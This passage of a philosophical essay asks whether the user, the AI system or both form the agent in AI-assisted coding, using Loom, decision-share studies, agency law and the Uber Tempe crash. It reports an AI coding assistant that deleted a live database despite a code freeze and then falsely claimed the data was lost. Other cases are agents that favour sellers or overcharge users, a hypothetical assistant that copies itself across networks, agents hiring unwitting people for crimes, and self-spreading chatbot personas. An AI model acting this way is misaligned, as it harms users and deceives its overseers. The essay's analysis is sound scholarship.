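In *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus (2023) turn a similar idea into a plan for AI safety research. They want to use language models without handing the work over to autonomous agents, whose goals might be hidden and dangerous. They prefer base models, which have not been further trained to act as helpful assistants. They regard a base model as a simulator that can continue a text in the manner of almost any character but has no preferences of its own about where the text should go, so the person supplies them. In their version of a cyborg, "the human is the only one steering", although a footnote adds that human and AI together function as an agent.

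Their main example is Loom, an interface that janus built. It generates several continuations of a text, displays them as branches of a tree, and lets the user choose which branch to continue. Janus often generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes more than a hundred, and usually chose again within a paragraph. Janus rarely needed to write, because choosing branches alone could take the text almost anywhere.

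A person who chooses one of N equally likely continuations supplies log₂ N bits of information, so a choice among five supplies about 2.3 bits. Fifty such choices in a row pick out one of 5⁵⁰ paths, or roughly 10³⁵. The person can therefore greatly influence a long text without writing a word of it, although they still leave a great deal to the model, which writes every sentence on every branch. Janus describes getting much more out of the system than went in, and calls the nature of the control "mysterious".

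One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that we don't know how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. A defender of the proposal agreed that the question was critical, and answered that the proposal aimed to work out how to build systems in which the human stays fully in control. This is a fair statement of the aim, but it implies that nobody had a test for whether a system achieves it. Kees and janus list the lack of a formal account of agency as a significant risk, since researchers might, without noticing, build a system in which the human is not the source of agency.

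Another commenter described long sessions in which the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, as a player stops noticing the game controller. Someone who had designed interfaces to produce this effect replied that a good one should be "invisible". The designer also found that seeing several continuations at once broke some of the immersion, because each looked like one arbitrary possibility among many. The smart racket is a reason to worry about invisible interfaces, because if users cannot feel where their own contribution ends, their sense of being in control is weak evidence that they are in control.

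A longer comment argued that "the human is doing the steering" captures something important but is false without qualification. Some steering also happens within the model's own steps, and simulated characters sometimes seem to pursue goals. Marks and colleagues similarly find it sensible to speak of a character's goals even if the network has none. Another participant expected that a cyborg might go wrong through "an emergent goal structure that wasn't really present in either part". If that happened, the joint system would be a better candidate for the agent than the person.

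Another objection was economic. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if a share p of a job takes no time once handed over, the whole job speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). Handing over nine-tenths of the work makes the job at most ten times faster, because the person still has to do the remaining tenth. People who steer closely will therefore face pressure to steer less. One reply was that fully automated systems would win eventually, but that it was not yet settled how far human steering could go.

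Today's coding agents are much closer to what Kees and janus warned against than to what they proposed. Developers train these models to pursue tasks, and the agent loop lets them do so for long stretches without a human choosing anything. Cyborgism may accurately describe a person working in Loom, who chooses at every paragraph, but the ordinary user of a coding agent chooses far less often.

### Who decides in coding sessions

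Anthropic's June 2026 study estimated what share of decisions users made in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed its meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

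In a typical session, the user prompted Claude about four times, and Claude worked after each prompt. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or it tended to correct them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words.

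Experts also succeeded more often. The strictest measure, verified success, counted a session only if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success about 30% of the time, and people in other occupations about 26%.

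These results show that what the user knows makes a difference, which supports including the user in the account, but they are less helpful in choosing between accounts. Someone who hires an architect decides most of what the house should be and little about how to build it, and the architect is still a separate agent. Someone who reaches for a cup decides to pick it up and leaves the details to their nervous system, but the reaching is entirely their own act. In both cases, the person's shares would be much like 70% and 20%. The expertise results are just as ambiguous, because skill helps musicians get more out of their instruments and also helps managers get more out of their staff, who are separate agents.

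Counting decisions also treats them as equal. Choosing a variable name and choosing to delete the old address field may each count as one execution decision, although only the deletion can lose the company's data. Counting also requires crediting each decision to either the developer or the model, but in a case of midtention the decision may not clearly belong to either, as when the model suggests sorting the addresses by country and the developer says "yes, that's what I meant".

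A language model made the attributions from the transcript alone, which adds to the difficulty because a transcript doesn't show what the user silently considered or accepted without thinking. Anthropic compared the classifications with automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but no automatic record shows who made a decision. The classifiers' labels also matched those of a stronger model on most sessions, though both models could be wrong in the same way about what counts as deciding. Anthropic says that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer.

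The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, so they may not be fully independent. Claude has fewer occasions to correct a user whose session goes smoothly, so that user may look more expert. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and where users probably decide least.

### The developer who reads nothing

The developer who approves the AI's work without properly reviewing it is the hardest case for the view that the user is the agent. Defenders of different versions of the view would have to treat this case differently.

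The developer's coding agent compares surprisingly well with Otto's notebook. It is always available, easy to consult and automatically trusted, but the developer has not previously endorsed its contents. Suppose the agent's log records that the script is discarding every postcode that contains letters. If the log is part of the developer's mind, then the developer already believes this, yet would be horrified to hear it. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa makes a similar point with a chemistry student who cheats in an exam by consulting cards copied from the textbook. The cards may do the job that memory does for a better student, but the student who cheats still does not know much chemistry. One can say that the developer and the log hold the belief together, but then the user alone is no longer the agent.

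Cyborgism implies more clearly that the rubber-stamping developer is not steering after the opening request. An approval prompt with two answers supplies at most one bit of information, and none if the answer is always "yes". The opening request does matter, because it set the goal and ruled out many other things the agent might have done. But the overnight developer made the same contribution, and the rubber-stamping developer's later approvals add nothing to it.

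The developer still meets Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions for being an autonomous agent, with a job to keep and standards to meet. But the migration may not be the developer's action, because it serves the developer's goals without coming from the developer, as when a nurse does everything for a patient. Unlike the patient, who did nothing, the developer pressed "yes" at the approval prompts, and each press was a deliberate act that let a command run. So the developer can be to blame for approving the deletion without reading it, even if the coding agent chose to delete.

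## The view that the AI system is the agent and the user stands outside it

If the coding agent chose to delete the old address field, perhaps it is an agent in its own right, and the developer is just its principal, the person it works for. "The agent" here means the scaffolded system.

### What the loop does on its own

Suppose the overnight developer's conversion script fails because some Japanese addresses have no street name, and the model rewrites it. No person takes part in that decision. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib observe in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents make countless decisions that no human thinks of or reviews, and that people delegate precisely to avoid making them.

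The loop can also continue with a different user. If the developer falls ill and a colleague takes over the session, the half-finished script, the tools and the conversation stay in place. The user need not be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. The fact that users can be replaced is only moderate evidence that they are outside the agent, because a ship's navigation team also survives changes of crew, and the crew are still parts of the team. The loop's ability to run without the user is stronger evidence. A navigation team could not plot a position with nobody aboard, whereas the migration continues while the developer is asleep.

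AI systems also do things that no user asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such actions on real websites, which had minimal real-world impact. Arbel and colleagues cite an earlier case, much like the database example, in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, despite an explicit instruction to freeze the code, and then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. If the user was part of the agent, the agent did something that part of it had just forbidden. This is possible, since people break their own resolutions, but it is simpler to say that the user gave an order and the system disobeyed it.

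Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on how agency is defined. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) uses a modest definition from Christian List and Philip Pettit, in which an agent represents how things are, has motivational states that specify how things should be, and acts on its surroundings when the two don't match. The coding agent has a description of the old address field, a goal of creating three new ones, and a script for making the change. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) instead assesses agency by a profile of seven capacities: representing the situation, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light but cannot plan, ranks low on this profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to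 deny that it is a limited kind of agent. The coding agent easily qualifies under either definition, even if it fails the stricter conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran and Almendros derive from living things.

### Principals and agents

In economics, a principal delegates decisions to an agent, as employers do to employees and shareholders to managers. Delegation is difficult because the agent usually knows things the principal doesn't. An employer cannot fully assess applicants before hiring one, or watch everything the new employee does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for problems to arise. If both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made it worthwhile for even a selfish agent to do the right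 thing. Without the same information, an agent with exactly the right incentives can still do the wrong thing by mistake. Even if the coding agent's only goal is to keep the database intact, it can lose addresses because the developer forgot to mention that some of them have five lines.

The common law also has a principal-agent relationship, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, by mutual consent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combines the legal and economic traditions and applies them to AI. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, for example, it is unclear whether the user has authorised every way of doing this or whether there are implicit limits, when the agent must come back for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. Lawyers have long experience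 with such questions, which all presuppose that the user and the agent are two parties. If the user were part of the agent, asking whether the agent had exceeded the user's authority would be more like asking whether someone had exceeded their own authority.

The usual remedies work less well on AI. A bonus may not change how a system does its task, monitoring is difficult when the system works faster than anyone can follow, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce a fine against it. American law also doesn't currently recognise the relationship. The 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the *Restatement* limits this description to "at present", and that legal scholars are divided. One compromise would be to apply agency law more readily to systems with more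 autonomy, so that it would fit the overnight migration better than the hands-on one.

Loyalty is another problem for the principal-agent picture. A human agent should act for the principal's benefit, but a company that offers an AI agent can give it instructions the user never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers. It finds the user a suitable product within budget but passes over a cheaper one, so it is working partly for the company. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for a related pattern, in which an agent recommends more expensive options to users it infers are wealthy, even if they have told it not to. The definition requires only that recommended prices vary systematically with wealth, and does not require an intention to exploit anyone. Such cases are a good reason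 to keep the user outside the agent, since it would be odd to count shoppers as part of a system that overcharges them. But they also show that the user may not be the only principal.

### What five roles leave to the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

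An operator plans the research and does most of it. The agent may suggest search queries or the next line of code, but it doesn't act until the operator invokes it or approves a suggestion. A collaborator might edit the agent's plan, let the agent read and summarise reports, do the data analysis themselves, and take over if the agent starts inventing references. A consultant leaves the agent in charge but gives it advice and preferences. The consultant can comment on drafts or pause the work, but cannot take it over directly.

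The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action. It would ask a consultant what sort of report they want, but with an approver it chooses the format itself and asks only for confirmation. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues think that the observer role may sometimes be best, for example when the material is so complex that a user who intervened would introduce errors.

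The principal-agent picture suits consultants and approvers best. Operators have delegated very little, so the AI system looks more like an instrument. Collaborators are principals for some tasks and colleagues for others. Observers have delegated almost everything, and with only an off-switch, they cannot correct a mistake without ending the job. The picture also fits approvers less well if they stop paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. Approvals are supposed to reflect what the principal wants, but these would result from the agent's own persuasion.

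Feng and colleagues also propose a test of autonomy that puts the outside view into practice. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of the required success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level of autonomy depends on how much help it needs to succeed. This is a sensible way to measure an agent's dependence on its user. But if the coding agent can migrate the database only with a collaborator who knows about foreign addresses, the successful run is evidence of what the two can do together, and the evaluator has learned only that the agent alone fails.

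### Agents under supervision

A decade ago, philosophers were debating whether anyone would be responsible if a self-driving car or military robot killed somebody. Some thought such machines acted so independently that nobody would be. Nyholm (2017) replied in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that the machines were agents, but not independent ones.

Nyholm grades agency by what an agent can do. Basic agency means pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. Principled agency also involves following rules, and supervised and deferential agency involves doing so under an authority who can stop the agent or take over. Responsible agency requires being able to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct in response. A self-driving car has all of these except responsible agency. A coding agent is a harder case because it will discuss its reasons and change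 its plan when the developer objects, though it is doubtful whether this amounts to taking responsibility.

It also matters who started the activity. When a child plays with its toys while its parents watch, the child is acting individually. When a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that it does so properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake, since a person chose the destination. Nyholm also imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative, with the child holding the gun. The adult is the responsible party despite doing little of the robbing, and Nyholm thinks people who supervise machines are responsible in much the same way.

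Several people often supervise one machine. In 2016 Google accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a fatal crash the same year, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the migration, the developer might be the one who can stop the agent and is best placed to watch it, while the preferences might be the company's and the understanding Anthropic's. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that it is often unclear who is responsible when many people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. The rubber-stamping developer poses another difficulty, because Nyholm's definition requires only that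 a supervisor *can* stop the agent, and this developer meets that requirement.

Köhler accepts that these machines are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with us. Most philosophers think that people going for a walk together, unlike people who happen to walk side by side, share an intention. On Michael Bratman's account, each person must intend that *they* do the thing, partly because the other intends it too. Their plans must fit together, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. A self-driving car can take a passenger home without any of this. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it has intentions, need only intend to reach the address. Giving one of them authority over the other doesn't make them collaborators, because a group with a chain of command still needs a shared intention.

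Köhler compares such systems to working animals instead. A police dog is an agent that its handler uses as an instrument. The trainer must train the dog well and warn about the risks, and the handler must not use it where it is too likely to hurt a bystander. If the dog is unpredictable, that is usually a reason to blame the people who chose to use it. By the same reasoning, a person is reckless if they send out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict what it will do.

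Köhler's account fits the overnight developer well. It fits the hands-on developer less well, because that developer and the coding agent adjust their plans to each other, although it is unclear whether the coding agent intends for the two of them to migrate the database together. The dog example also helps correct the view that the AI extends the user, because it shows that a thing can be someone's instrument without being part of them and still be an agent.

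### Delegated and symbiotic agency

Some AI assistants are meant to stay with their users all day. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines one that simultaneously detects a critical warning from a system at work, messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, unless the messages are about an injured child. The assistant has to work out what matters to this user now without being asked.

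Dias Ferreira distinguishes three forms of agency. An autonomous agent acts for nobody else, like a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A delegated agent acts for a principal, as a coding agent does when it completes a task for a developer. The principal gives it limited, revocable authority, called a mandate. Symbiotic agency is a kind of delegated agency in which the mandate continues beyond a single task. The agent keeps track of the principal's situation, estimates their condition and adapts to them within authorised limits. Whether an agent is autonomous or delegated depends only on the mandate, so an agent whose goals all came from someone else is still autonomous if nobody now holds a mandate over it.

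Dias Ferreira uses the word "symbiotic" but still treats the person as separate from the agent. The assistant can never observe the user's condition directly and has to infer it, as it does other facts about the world, and its authority is only lent to it. The user is not always the only person in charge. A vendor may own the agent and be able to shut it down while a customer holds the mandate. In the database migration, the company might be the principal and the developer only the delegator, the person who assigns the task.

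The scheme has not been tested empirically, and it handles disobedience awkwardly. Dias Ferreira writes that a system can "lose agency" if its behaviour drifts outside what it was authorised to do. We wouldn't say that an accountant who embezzles from a client has lost agency. The accountant betrayed the client while acting as the client's agent, and we need to be able to say the same about an AI system that deletes a database during a code freeze.

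### Which AI did it?

To hold an AI system to account separately from its user, we would need to know which system acted. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, the rest insist they stayed within the user's instructions, and it is hard even to count the agents.

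They distinguish two ways to identify an AI. Thin identification links each of its actions to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person was negligent. Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit a reason to behave. They think thin identification is necessary but insufficient, and compare AI agents to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way to foresee the attack, but the employee could have prevented it by not committing it.

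The example of the twins Anna and Betty illustrates thick identification. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, they can let Anna take every punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Whether two individuals should count as one agent therefore depends on how their goals are related.

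By the same reasoning, the developer and the coding agent should count as one unit for this purpose only if their goals are joined in something like the way the second pair of twins' are. Arbel and colleagues think that an AI's goals are never simply a copy of its user's, because they come from its training data, two kinds of reward during later training, the company's instructions and its surroundings, as well as the user's request. If that is right, treating the pair as one hybrid agent would repeat the mistake about Anna, since a penalty on the developer gives the coding agent no reason to change. It would also obscure whether the developer took reasonable care, because judging that requires separating what the developer did from what the system did.

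A coding agent owns nothing, so there seems to be nothing a court could take from it. Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. The AIs running an A-corp would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, the legal boundaries between A-corps should come to match the real boundaries between AI agents. This is speculative, and it may be of little use for a coding agent that exists for one night. But the case against punishing one party for another's choices doesn't depend on whether A-corps would work. The proposal also places the human outside the agent, as its owner.

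### Goals that come from someone else

It may be a mistake to look for the AI's own goals. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that what people call agentic AI is delegated human agency, carried out through workflow automation. When such a system does something alarming, this shows only that computers now act faster than people can oversee them. On this view, a loop that got all its goals from the developer has no goals of its own, and the developer carries out the migration at a distance.

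The premise is only partly true of current systems. Chai and Railton agree that humans mostly set the end goals, while the system forms the sub-goals and plans. But sub-goals can matter a lot. The developer asked only for the new format, and the decision to discard any address that didn't fit may have been the coding agent's. Arbel and colleagues also list influences other than the user's request, so some of what the system pursues may not come from the user, even indirectly.

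A goal can belong to an agent even if somebody else supplied it. A bookkeeper prepares a company's accounts because the employer asked for them, but the goal is still the bookkeeper's because it now guides what they do, including how they respond to a missing receipt. Similarly, the developer's request continues to guide the coding agent at two in the morning, when the developer is asleep and has no view about Japanese addresses.

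Unlike a coding agent, the bookkeeper took the job for their own reasons, such as the salary, and can resign or refuse to falsify the accounts. The bookkeeper is also personally liable for fraud. A coding agent may refuse some requests, but it didn't apply for the job, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to agree to act for someone, as the common law requires. *Asymmetric Communication* therefore has good grounds for insisting that responsibility stays with people, at least for now. It doesn't follow that those people are the ones acting, or that they are part of what acts, since a police dog also acts without having chosen its job.

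The comparison with employees works best for the overnight developer, who is like a client leaving a contractor to finish a job by morning. The rubber-stamping developer is more like a manager who signs whatever an employee submits. The comparison works least well for the hands-on developer, because a manager who reads every line, supplies the crucial facts and keeps correcting the employee is doing part of the job, and we might well say that they did it together.

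## The view that the user is a part the system uses

The rubber-stamping developer also does part of the job, though much less of it than the hands-on developer. Suppose the coding agent needs a six-digit login code that arrives on the developer's phone. It asks for the code, the developer types it in, and the migration continues. In the agent loop, asking the developer is another tool call with an unusually slow reply. On this view, the developer is roughly a part that the system uses when it needs something only a person can supply.

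A part of an agent does not have to be in charge of it. A clerk in a company's post room is part of the company but does not set its strategy, and may not know it. Similarly, a person might be part of a larger agent because they supply labour, such as carrying a parcel from a van to a front door. They might instead supply legitimacy, so that a company can say a human approved every command, or take the blame when something goes wrong.

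In the partnership that Hollnagel and Woods describe, the person shares control, usually for their own purposes. In this view, the person contributes to the outcome without helping to control it, and serves a purpose that isn't their own. The engineers' rule excluded the rubber-stamping developer from the joint system. But the developer's approvals let the company reassure its customers, which a script that always clicked "yes" could not do, so the developer may be an essential part for that purpose.

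### The reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a journalist and science fiction writer, calls a person in this position a reverse centaur. In Doctorow's usage, an ordinary centaur is a person whom a machine assists. Publishers Weekly's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book, gives the examples of someone riding a bicycle or wearing a hearing aid. In a talk excerpted by onfocus (2025), Doctorow described the reverse centaur as "a squishy meat appendage for an uncaring machine". The book more soberly defines it as "a human who is conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*. The word "conscripted" excludes people who merely assist a machine, such as by loading paper into a printer.

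Doctorow's 2025 talk gave the example of a hospital that buys an AI system for reading X-rays and could use the same software in two ways. It could give radiologists a second opinion. They would look again whenever the system flagged a tumour they might have missed, and might get through 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. These radiologists would be centaurs. But Doctorow expects the seller to propose dismissing nine-tenths of the radiologists and having the rest check the system's diagnoses at a speed no person could sustain. They would still sign the diagnoses, so they would take the blame for any tumour the system missed.

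The publisher's description of the book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), adds a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code. The rubber-stamping developer could be in the same position. If the company expects several hundred approvals a day, nobody could read all the code, and the log would look the same as a careless developer's.

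It is less clear what the larger agent is. A machine sets the radiologist's pace, but the hospital's managers bought the machine and decided how many radiologists to keep. According to the publisher's description, we should ask "who it's doing it for and who it's doing it to". The natural answer is that the larger agent is the hospital, which includes both the AI system and the radiologist. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a forum post about the book, praises its account of who controls present-day AI but objects to treating that account as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary. If an AI system pursued goals that no owner had given it, a person could be its assistant without any manager benefiting.

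### How blame reaches the nearest person

The second hospital keeps its radiologists partly so that there is somebody to blame. Elish (2019) had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish writes that the person may become "simply a component", whether or not anyone intended this.

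One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane, and kept pulling when the nose needed to go down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was at its highest, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

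Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but objects to how the system had divided responsibility beforehand. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly, especially after long periods of watching a machine fly, but the certificate covers only the software, not how software and pilot work together. The autopilot on Flight 447 had handed over as designed, so under that standard the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

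Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed certain commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which an operator appears to have had a chance to act. Elish chose a few cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often moral crumple zones occur. The cases also concern public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and not legal liability.

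### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The sequence below follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

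| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
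| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

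Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent a crash without exceeding its set braking limit. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. The car therefore relied most on the operator in the worst emergencies, and in this one the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

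Uber switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. This case is probably the best evidence that a person can serve as a part in someone else's system, because Uber relied on Vasquez to do what a component of the car would otherwise have done.

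Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn before the crash, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones in less than a year.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight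 of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone.

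Elish wrote about the crash before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones. The outcome largely fits that expectation, since the only person convicted was the one nearest the accident. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she had a clear view of Herzberg for over five seconds. She could have prevented this death, but Uber had set up its testing in a way that meant an operator would probably fail to prevent a death eventually.

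It is also hard to see how someone who was only a component could take the blame. Vasquez could be charged with endangerment, unlike Volvo's braking system, because she was a person with duties who could have done otherwise. A moral crumple zone works only if people still regard the operator as an agent.

### People whom AI agents hire

Uber's managers hired Vasquez, but AI agents can now hire people too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people, who are called taskers. In February 2026, one agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook notes that the site is opaque and that some of its users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that AI agents can hire people than that they often do.

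Krook's main concern is crime. An AI agent planning a bank robbery for its user could hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it, and a third to teach the user to pick locks. None of them would need to know about the robbery. In English law, someone who is unknowingly used to commit a crime is called an innocent agent. Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the husband. According to a criminal law textbook, the law treats the person who physically commits such a crime "as a puppet".

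A tasker's liability therefore depends mainly on what they know, although deliberately avoiding the truth may not protect them. Cases in which no human planned the crime are harder. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, and it hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend this, the developer didn't foresee it, the taskers may not understand it, and a court cannot convict the AI agent. Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios, and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. This count overstates the gap in liability, because one of the four parties is the AI agent itself, and a crime needs only one guilty party.

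If the user hides their identity, the tasker may be the only person the police can find. Krook thinks this would give them a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible, which would create another moral crumple zone. Some of Krook's own proposals could make this worse. They include strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence, for users and taskers when the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. The tasker usually knows less about the plan than anyone else, and knowing in general that AI agents are risky would not help the van driver to guess that this job involves a bank. (Arbel and colleagues' rules for identifying AI agents would help more, by tracing the plan to its user.)

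A tasker could be a part of the AI agent, a contractor or a tool. The person who brings the Pepsi is a contractor, since they know what the job is, accept it for money and leave when it is done. The deceived van driver is also a contractor for the driving, but the law treats them as a tool in the robbery. Neither seems to be a part of the agent. Krook writes that an AI agent gains the physical abilities and senses of the people it hires, but I don't gain a plumber's hands by hiring a plumber. The case for calling a tasker a part would be stronger if an agent paid the same person every day to inspect a warehouse, planned around their reports and noticed when one was missing, though the tasker would still be much like an employee.

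### Users who spread AI personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes users who, unlike the taskers, may not know that they are working for somebody. Their chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on personas that talked about awakening, recursion and spirals. The users posted the personas' texts online. Some texts, called seeds, were prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Others, called spores, were meant to let somebody recreate a particular persona later. Some users also campaigned for AI rights or started communities around the personas.

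Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seem to get users to help them spread. A persona cannot paste itself into a stranger's chat, so the user does this for it, much as a cell copies a virus. If this is accurate, the user is helping the persona spread, which may not be a goal they chose.

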